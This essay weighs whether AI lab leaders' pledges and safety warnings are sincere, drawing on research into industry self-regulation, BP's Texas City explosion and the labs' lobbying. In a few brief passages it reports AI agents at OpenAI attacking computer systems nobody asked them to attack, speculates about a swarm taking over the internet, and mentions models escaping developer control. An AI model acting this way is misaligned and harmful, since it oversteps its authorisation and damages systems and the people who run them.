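Well-paid people can still make a sacrifice by giving their money away. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations. He did not say in the essay when the founders would give, to whom, or whether anyone could enforce their pledges.

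The founders seem to have made their promise by early 2023, when the recruiter mentioned it to Vendrov. Vendrov remembered a pledge of two-thirds of their equity, so they may have raised the figure later or he may have misremembered it. A pledge made then attracted little public praise, which suggests it was sincere, but it is also easier to promise a fortune before you have it.

Leaders of other labs have made weaker promises. Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, and Sam Altman signed it with his husband in 2024. Signers promise to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but the pledge is a moral commitment, not a legal contract. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, found that only one couple among the living Americans who signed in 2010 had fulfilled the pledge. The others haven't broken it, because they can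 still leave the money in their wills.

A completed gift is much better evidence than a pledge. Someone who transfers shares to a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable giving, can't take them back, although the money may sit there for years before it reaches a working charity. Outsiders can now check some of this at Anthropic, because American securities rules require directors and senior officers of public companies to report gifts of their shares within two business days.

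Giving away a large percentage of a fortune can be less of a sacrifice than it sounds. A founder with $5 billion who gave away 80% would still have $1 billion, and an employee with $40 million who gave the same share would keep $8 million. Neither would have to live much differently. Still, giving away $4 billion is more than most rich people do, and someone who cared only about money wouldn't do it.

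Even a binding pledge is better evidence of generosity than of a commitment to safety. When Altman signed the Giving Pledge, he said he intended to support technology that creates abundance. A pledge also doesn't remove the conflict between safety and profit. If a founder has pledged 80% of her shares and their value rises by $100 million after a risky release, she keeps $20 million of the gain and her charities get $80 million. The pledge weakens her selfish reason to approve the release, but if she cares about the charities, it also gives her a new and more respectable reason to approve it.

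### Who a sacrifice test turns away

The same pay cut is much harder on some people than on others. A researcher with rich parents might hardly notice losing $50,000 a year, while one who supports her own parents might be unable to accept it, however much she cares about AI risk. Strategic Finance's *Employee pay in social cause organizations* points out that many employees can't afford to trade pay for a cause. It also warns that low pay can make vacancies harder to fill, attract less skilled applicants and increase turnover. An employer that treats accepting low pay as proof of commitment will partly be selecting people with family money.

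Employers could reduce the unfairness by paying a decent salary and comparing any sacrifice with what the applicant could afford. But making that comparison means asking about savings and dependents, which is intrusive and in some places legally risky, and a pretender could lie about those too.

Sacrifice is also weak evidence of good judgment. If a lab always favors applicants who would give up more, it will rank highest the person who would give up everything, who may be a fanatic. Someone who gave up so much to join may also find it hard to admit that the lab's strategy is wrong. Besley and Ghatak warned that matching staff to a mission can entrench conservatism and resistance to new ideas. A safety team needs people who would give up a bonus to stop a dangerous release, and who would also notice when the evidence showed that the release was safe.

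## Did pledges of good conduct in other industries predict behavior?

Researchers can test whether a public pledge of good conduct predicts behavior when many companies have signed it, many others haven't, and someone measures what they all do. AI has too few companies for such a test, but researchers have tested pledges by chemical makers, electric utilities and investment funds this way.

A pledge could predict behavior in two ways. Companies that sign might already behave better than the rest, in which case a signature helps outsiders recognize them. Or signing might lead a company to improve, even if it started out worse than average.

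### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favorable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful ones suffered for the failures of careless ones. Jennifer Nash, who studies environmental codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

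The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required every member to follow it. The code included more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to have a program for reducing waste but could decide how much to cut. Each company assessed its own progress, the code required no outside check, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

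King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested the program with data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. American plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, and King and Lenox used the records from 1987, before the program began, to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business.

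Members tended to work in more polluting parts of the industry, and they also polluted more than similar non-members. After the program began, they improved no faster than non-members and possibly more slowly. The evidence for slower improvement is weaker, because the difference disappeared in a test that relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a typical member could have truthfully announced a large reduction since signing. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the pledge had little to do with it. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. If so, the good it did was among companies that had not signed.

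Dirtier companies had more to gain from joining. After an accident, a member could argue that it had followed the industry's accepted practice, so membership worked like insurance. Membership also made good and bad companies harder to tell apart. When a program appeals most to the worst companies, economists call it adverse selection. A second problem is moral hazard, in which people who have insurance take less care. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more fully.

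Expelling members who break the rules may keep the worst companies from applying. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programs in 2003, using data on more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, more polluting companies tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programs that didn't attract polluters had a history of expelling members. Lenox only speculates that expulsion made the difference, and four programs are too few to show that it did. But signaling theory would predict this pattern, since a company that doesn't intend to keep a promise has more to fear from a program that expels members.

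### Electric utilities that joined early and late

In 1995 the US Department of Energy and the electric utilities set up the Climate Challenge, in which utilities volunteered to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. The industry hoped to prevent legislation, and the program had no penalties.

*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studied 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 had helped negotiate a voluntary environmental program and joined it at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 never joined. The study measured each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000, adjusting for differences such as fuel and plant age.

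As a group, the participants cut their emissions no more than the utilities that stayed out. The early joiners did cut more than the non-participants, but the late joiners did not. Knowing that a utility had signed would therefore have been almost no help in predicting its later emissions without also knowing when it signed.

Utilities that joined early may not have had purer motives than those that joined later. They had already spent more on pollution controls, and the Department of Energy had suggested that participants might get credit for past reductions if the government ever introduced tradable emission permits. They also faced more political pressure and depended more on regulators.

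Late joiners had invested even less in pollution controls than the utilities that never joined. By the time they joined, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Such pressure increases membership, but it also gives companies that don't plan to change a good reason to sign.

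### Investors who promised to invest responsibly

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), launched in 2006 with support from the United Nations, commit investors to consider environmental, social and governance issues, or ESG. By the end of 2021, nearly 4,000 organizations managing more than $120 trillion had signed. Signatories pay a fee and report each year on what they have done.

*Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2021) examined 448 American mutual funds whose managers pick their own stocks. In the six quarters after a fund's parent company signed the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), investors put in extra money equal to about 4.9% of the fund's assets per quarter, or nearly 30% in all. The funds' ESG scores, which average the ratings of the companies they hold, did not improve. The funds also did not buy more shares in highly rated companies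 or sell more shares in poorly rated ones. The PRI removed no signatories during the study period, so a fund could attract the new money without changing how it invested.

Kim and Yoon define a greenwasher as a signatory with a strong interest in money and a weak one in ESG. They can't observe motives, so they argue that a signatory is more likely to be a greenwasher if signing brought in money and its ESG performance didn't improve. This is reasonable, but some fund managers may have pressed companies in private to behave better, which the data would miss. The ratings are also poor measures of virtue. Two leading rating agencies hardly agreed on which funds in this sample were better, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

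The pledge predicted behavior better in other countries. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared 684 signatories around the world with investors that hadn't signed, using the average of three agencies' ratings. It also used the signatories' own reports to the PRI about how much of their stock holdings they managed with ESG in mind.

| Signatories | ESG score relative to non-signatories in the same region |
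|---|---|
| Outside the US, all | Higher by 13% of a standard deviation |
| Outside the US, reported using ESG for all their stocks | Higher by 17% |
| US, reported using ESG for all their stocks | No clear difference |
| US, reported no use of ESG | Lower by 26% |

A difference of 13% of a standard deviation is small. It would move an average investor from the 50th percentile to roughly the 55th. But signatories outside the US also improved after joining, compared with similar investors that didn't sign, while American signatories did not.

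The American signatories in the last row were more likely to have joined late, to sell to the general public and to have had poor recent returns. A respectable label could help an investment company that is losing customers attract new ones. Gibson Brandon and colleagues also found that signing brought in new money in the US but not elsewhere, which may be why it attracted more opportunists there.

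Some American investors may have been sincere but unsure what the law allowed. Fund managers have a legal duty to their clients, and US regulators have changed their position on whether that duty lets managers consider ESG. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, clarified in 2013 that fund managers may consider it. British signatories' scores then rose relative to those of British non-signatories. If the clarification caused the rise, some signatories had been willing to keep their promise all along.

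### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019 more than 180 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group. They committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked who at each company had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said their board of directors had not approved it. Boards normally approve major changes in a company's direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives didn't expect the statement to change how their companies treated anyone. A chief executive could answer that the company already treated everyone well.

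In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024) found no evidence that companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement had put employees, customers or communities first, either before or after signing. Their 2020 draft reported that signatories broke environmental and labor laws more often than other companies in the same industries. Recorded violations depend partly on how closely regulators look, but signatories were not noticeably more law-abiding. In Columbia Business School's summary of the research, Rajgopal asks why anyone should bother with such commitments if nobody can hold companies to them.

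In the one contrary result, Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that signatories were more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Leaving a country costs money, and nobody had the invasion in mind in 2019, so this is a fairer test of a general disposition than anything the companies could have prepared for. But the effect was small, and leaving also won praise from customers at home.

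### Advertised and perceived values

In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared what companies say about themselves with what their employees say about them. They read the websites of the large American companies in the S&P 500 and noted which values each one advertised. Most advertised several, and integrity was among the most common. Companies that advertised a value performed no better financially than companies that didn't.

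Employees at hundreds of companies answered survey questions about whether management's actions matched its words and whether managers were honest and ethical. Companies whose employees answered more favorably tended to be more productive and profitable.

The study measured financial success, not good conduct, so it doesn't show that employees can predict which companies will behave well. Success may also make employees think better of their managers. The surveyed companies had applied to appear on a list of the best places to work, which the worst employers probably don't do. Still, a company can write whatever it likes on its website, while its employees see whether it keeps a promise that becomes expensive. If they answer anonymously, they have little reason to flatter the company.

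### BP before the Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit that made gasoline components. A gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. Liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapor exploded. The blast injured about 180 people and killed 15, who were in or near temporary trailers that stood too close to the unit.

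BP's stated goal was "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment", and the safety measure it watched most closely was how often workers got hurt. In 2004, the injury rate at its Texas City refinery was the lowest in the refinery's history and far below the industry average, but three workers died there that year.

The injury rate mostly counts common accidents, such as falls and cuts. Engineers distinguish these from failures of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the pipes and tanks. A refinery can cut its injury rate by making everyone hold the handrail, even as its alarms stop working and its pipes wear thin. Because explosions are rare, a plant can grow more dangerous for years without having one, while its injury rate may improve.

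The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that BP had relied on this misleading number while process safety deteriorated. BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999, soon after it merged with the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, and asked for another 25% for 2005. The vent stack was an outdated design that released its contents into the air, and both owners had passed up chances to connect it to a flare that would have burned them off safely. Bonuses at the refinery depended much more on costs than on safety, and the safety part was based on the injury rate.

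The workers' accounts were a better guide to the danger than the statistics. A few months before the explosion, the refinery's manager hired consultants to ask workers about safety. Many said that they were afraid of a catastrophe, and that managers rewarded production and staying within budget above everything else. The consultants wrote that they had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they could die that day. They reported in January 2005, about two months before the explosion killed 15 people.

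BP's leaders may have been sincere about safety. They may have cared a great deal about injuries and taken the falling injury rate as proof that the refinery was safe. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. But BP's maintenance spending was better evidence of its commitment than its goals were, because the spending showed what BP did when safety and money conflicted.

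BP promised to reform after the explosion at its Texas City refinery. In 2009 federal inspectors proposed fining the company $87 million, saying it had failed to fix hazards there as agreed. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had leased, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Executives were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury.

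### When pledges did predict conduct

A pledge seems to predict conduct better when someone outside the company can check it and punish a breach. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects plants itself. Twice it gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which then inspected the plant and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later gave similar conditions for success, including pressure from regulators or campaigners and impartial checks, often by a third party.

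Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants between 1993 and 2003 that had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to find and report their own violations of the law. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) reports that plants were more likely to keep this promise if inspectors paid close attention to them and their competitors, but less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat from the regulator. Plants with a poor compliance record were also less likely to follow through.

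So heavy inspection of a whole industry made promises more reliable, while pressing a particular plant to make one seems to have produced worse promises. Perhaps managers who volunteer under a general threat already have some wish to comply, while those who sign to escape a specific threat mainly want the regulator to leave them alone. Pledges worked least well for companies with poor records, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use them to reform the worst companies.

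Like the legal penalties for AI labs, these conditions make a pledge a better predictor of behavior but not better evidence of sincerity. People living near a nuclear plant would probably accept that, and would have reason to worry only if the regulator weakened, because the company's own motives would then start to matter.

Joining early can help outsiders judge a company's commitment even when a program has no penalties. But it helps only while few have joined, and a company can rush to join because it knows people admire early joiners. In the Climate Challenge, a utility's past spending on pollution controls was harder to fake than early signing.

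### Can a pledge made for show become real?

Some scholars argue that even an insincere promise can change an organization. To appear sincere, a company has to write a policy and hire people to run it, and those people may believe in it. Managers who repeat a commitment for years may come to accept it, or at least find it awkward to contradict. Critics and employees can also quote the promise back at the company.

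In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik described a government agency in a formerly communist country that adopted new budgeting methods to satisfy outsiders, while its officials kept making decisions the old way. To keep up appearances, the agency needed people trained in the new methods. These people believed in the methods, and as they grew in number and rose through the agency, it began to use them in earnest.

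Responsible Care also changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security program now included third-party checks. The industry had publicly promised continuous improvement, so it would have found it hard to argue that its critics were applying the wrong standard.

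But the delay is a problem for this argument. For at least the first six years, members improved no faster than nonmembers, and the changes came after outsiders had measured their emissions and published the results. Without that data, the industry might have kept praising its own conduct. According to the Tuck School of Business, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program.

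An empty pledge can also do harm by delaying regulation. The utilities and chemical companies both hoped that voluntary pledges would keep the government from regulating them. If a pledge delays a law by ten years and takes ten years to change anyone's behavior, the public may be worse off than without it.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

King and Lenox could compare members with more than a thousand other companies. There are only about ten frontier labs, and most have published safety frameworks, which leaves few labs for comparison. Even if the three most careful labs had also been the first to sign a pledge, three cases would be too few to show whether signing early was a sign of care. But a small industry can police itself more easily, because each member can watch the others. The nuclear industry also had few companies, but regulation limited how much they competed, while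 AI labs compete intensely for customers and researchers.

AI also changes faster than the chemical industry. A chemical plant makes much the same products for decades, so researchers can follow its emissions from year to year, but an AI lab may replace its best model within months and rewrite its promises nearly as often. Responsible Care took more than ten years to add outside checks to part of its program. In that time, an AI company could grow from a small research group into one of the largest businesses in the world.

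Measurement is the hardest difference to overcome. American chemical companies had to report their toxic emissions every year, and King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody has a comparable record of how much each lab adds to the risk of a catastrophe. Labs can count the harmful requests their models refuse or the tests their models pass. These numbers may be useful, as BP's injury rate was for preventing falls, but they could improve every year while a more serious danger grew.

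For the rare disasters that worry AI safety researchers most, the Texas City refinery is therefore probably a closer comparison than the pollution studies. People who wanted to know whether the refinery was safe could have asked the workers, read the maintenance budget or checked whether the alarms worked, but they would have had to get inside to do most of that.

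## Are AI leaders' warnings sincere or a business strategy?

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies had to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed with him within hours. Commentators then argued for weeks about whether any of them were sincere.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

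Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. The rest depended on other companies and governments, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Under his proposal, Anthropic would therefore make few sacrifices that its competitors did not also make.

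### The case for a business strategy

A warning about a model's dangers can also advertise it, since a model that might take over the internet could presumably also do useful work for a business. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes a loop in which Anthropic releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous such models are, and then asks for rules that only a handful of labs can afford. He accepts that swarms of agents are a real security problem, but objects that Anthropic's remedies always seem to favor the companies already in the lead.

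Talk of future catastrophe may also draw attention away from harm that AI companies are doing now. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 objected to a report that measured a model's danger by its computing power. It said the report ignored the theft of creative work, the exploitation of workers who clean up models' output, and the pollution of the information people rely on. These harms can be expensive for a company. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It would therefore have good reason to draw attention elsewhere, although its warnings evidently didn't keep it from having to pay.

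The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules that should restrain them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Trent argues that audits and incident reports cost a large lab little but could put a startup out of business.

The timing of the September warnings made people more suspicious. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) points out that American labs had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers while Chinese companies were offering similar models at a fraction of the price. He quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI panicked before their planned share sales and want the government to ban open-source competitors in the name of safety.

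Musk's behavior looked especially opportunistic. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and accused it of gambling with people's lives, Musk called the affair a "psy op". Within days he agreed that the danger was serious and took credit for warning about it first.

The capture theory doesn't fully fit laws like New York's RAISE Act. They apply only to developers above a high threshold, so a startup that can't afford a $100 million training run would be exempt. Companies just large enough to be covered have more to fear. So do companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because they can't control what other people do with a copy.

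McNamee's version can also be compared with what the labs did two months earlier, in July 2026, when Nvidia organized a public letter against restricting open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI's signature is hard to reconcile with a plan to ban such models, although a company gives up very little by signing a letter. Anthropic's decision not to sign fits the theory, but it also fits a sincere worry, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

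### The case that they mean it

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all of these stories clearly false. He argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

To support the first point, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

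In the 2023 round of the same survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a risk of about 10% or more, depending on the question's wording, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. The median answer was 5% for most wordings. Only 15% of the researchers invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. But the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

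So "just as concerned" is roughly right. Musk has accepted an estimate of about a 10% chance of extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the risk above 10% within ten years. Both figures are higher than the typical researcher's answer in 2023, but not far higher.

Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks and now campaign to warn people about the danger. He is wrong to say that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton worked at Google for a decade. But Hinton left in 2023 so he could speak freely, and he has no AI product to promote. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, runs an AI company and isn't worried.

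All this shows that AI companies did not invent the danger to sell software, but any particular chief executive could still be repeating other people's sincere warnings without believing them.

The argument that such warnings would be a foolish business strategy is fairly strong. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes cause cancer, and it is hard to imagine one advertising the risk to attract smokers. A company that says its product might kill everyone invites stricter laws, and its statements can be quoted against it in lawsuits. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in 2017 called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible", built a large AI business without such warnings.

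But companies sometimes try foolish plans, and a warning that alarms the public may still impress recruits. Leaders can also believe a warning and use it to sell their products. In testimony to Canada's parliament, recorded by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger said the claim that the warnings are a publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the worries are decades older than the companies. He also acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the danger to promote a product.

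### What the leaders said before they had companies

Someone who warned about AI before he could profit from it probably wasn't advertising. Such early warnings are better documented for some leaders than for others. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Elon Musk said in 2014, the year before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

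In February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By May, he was writing to Musk that if somebody was going to build it anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched that December. The three months between the warning and the business plan are short enough that they could suggest a strategy, but someone who sincerely believed the warning might well have made the same plan.

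Alexander's main example is Amodei. On October 27, 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he joined a discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on how to make advanced AI safe. Alexander cites the 62-page transcript as evidence that Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity.

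Amodei was mostly a skeptic in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, which Open Philanthropy published as a full transcript. In it, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and, once it is powerful enough, covers everything in smiley faces. Amodei replied that this seemed like "a very strangely written AI". According to the summary MIRI published (2014), he found this whole class of failures implausible. He suspected that many AIs dangerous enough to end the world would first fail through their own mistakes about how the world works. He also expected that people could inspect an AI's plans and switch it off if they didn't like them.

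He did agree that a very intelligent machine could in principle pursue a pointless goal, and he thought it dangerous for an AI to build people's reactions into its plans. But he said the field Yudkowsky was trying to create might or might not deserve to be taken seriously. These views were not the "exact same warnings" that Alexander says the leaders gave before they had companies.

By 2017 Amodei was closer to his present position. He was an OpenAI employee working mainly on safety, and he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes from the same month, records his view that the most valuable safety research would also help with problems AI systems already had. Amodei also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid a race. Hedley told the New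 Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

The 2013 transcript may help the case for Amodei's sincerity. He seems to have become worried gradually, as AI improved, rather than starting with a conviction and looking for ways to use it. By 2017 he had joined a lab but did not yet run a company. He also changed his mind about what to do. In the 2026 essay he wrote that slowing AI down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. A critic could reply that Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead of it in 2026, when a slowdown would suit it better.

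### Sincere leaders who should not set the pace

Someone's early belief in the danger doesn't tell us what they would give up for safety today. Alexander's argument is about belief, and he has been more critical of the companies' conduct. *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, by Akash, shares an earlier essay in which Alexander compared OpenAI's safety statement to one ExxonMobil might issue about climate change.

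Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei believes what he writes but doubts that Altman or Musk do. He still doesn't want Amodei to set the pace. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way, and that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. As evidence, Karpf says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

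That is a weak test, because selling shares doesn't make a model more dangerous, except perhaps by adding investors who want quick profits. Altman called off OpenAI's planned 2026 share sale, saying that everything happening with safety made it a bad time, but Karpf trusts him less.

A better reason for doubt is Amodei's own strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". He hopes that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards by showing that a careful company can succeed. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI laws, Amodei says the strategy works far better if the company following it is at the frontier (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He may be right, but if staying at the frontier is good for safety, he can defend almost any commercial decision as a safety measure, and he could do so in good faith.

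Karpf's conclusion does not depend on anyone's motives, just as a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, however honest she is. Motives may not matter much to the outcome either. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands, which could happen whether or not the fear is sincere.

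Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei asks governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. But a company that helps write such a requirement can still shape it to suit itself, so companies' detailed requests to lawmakers are better evidence of their sincerity than their essays.

### Which laws the labs supported

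If the warnings were a plot to win strict rules, the leading labs should have lobbied for them, and they had two chances to do so in California. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers.

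| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, got much of it, then gave lukewarm support | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European rules |
| Google | Opposed it | Belonged to trade groups that lobbied against it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Took no prominent public position |

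OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the stricter bill, the opposite of what the capture theory predicts. OpenAI's strategy seems instead to have been to call for regulation while resisting specific rules. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have had good reasons to change his mind about licensing, but the change also suited OpenAI, which by then had much more to release.

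OpenAI also subpoenaed Calvin in 2025 and demanded his private messages about SB 53, which his group supported. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, had been funding its critics.

Musk's support for SB 1047 counts in his favor because the bill would have covered xAI, though it would also have burdened OpenAI, the rival he was suing. But in September 2026, the same week Musk called for the industry to take safety seriously, xAI again asked a court to block a Minnesota law against using AI to make nude images of people without their consent. Legum notes that the company was facing numerous lawsuits over such images. xAI may have legal objections unrelated to safety, but it chose to fight the law rather than accept a restriction on what it sells now.

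Anthropic's support for SB 53 is harder to interpret. The company already did most of what the law requires, so the law changed little for Anthropic while binding its rivals. Amodei told Calvin that supporting the bill was politically dangerous at the time and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version. The danger was real, since Sacks made his accusation about two weeks after Newsom signed the bill. Letters showing which stronger terms Anthropic requested would be better evidence than Amodei's recollection.

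### Political money

AI companies and their leaders have also spent money on opposite sides of elections. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes most state regulation of AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI has said it does not fund the group. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups, which back industry-friendly candidates in state elections. Google had not set up a comparable group by early 2026.

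Brockman's donations are his own and don't prove what Altman thinks. But they are some evidence against the view that OpenAI's leaders want strict rules, whether for safety or to shut out rivals. Anthropic's gift is consistent with both motives, since new safeguards would also bind its competitors.

Suspicion of safety advocates also has sponsors, so critics who question the advocates' funding should expect scrutiny of their own. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop". Johnston runs a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies, so he has a side in the dispute, and he concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI.

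### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company had not expected the public to read the draft, so it is better evidence than any essay of what Anthropic asks for in private.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Labs could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't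 depend on the results. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the evaluators wouldn't need a license and that the government would have to prove the danger to a court. The bill would also override some state laws.

Many of the angriest critics were people who worry about AI risk. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. He argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could prevent stronger laws later. He thinks it reads as if Anthropic's business interests had won. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no law at all, because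 it would remove so many state protections. In 2025 Amodei had publicly opposed a proposal to ban states from regulating AI for ten years.

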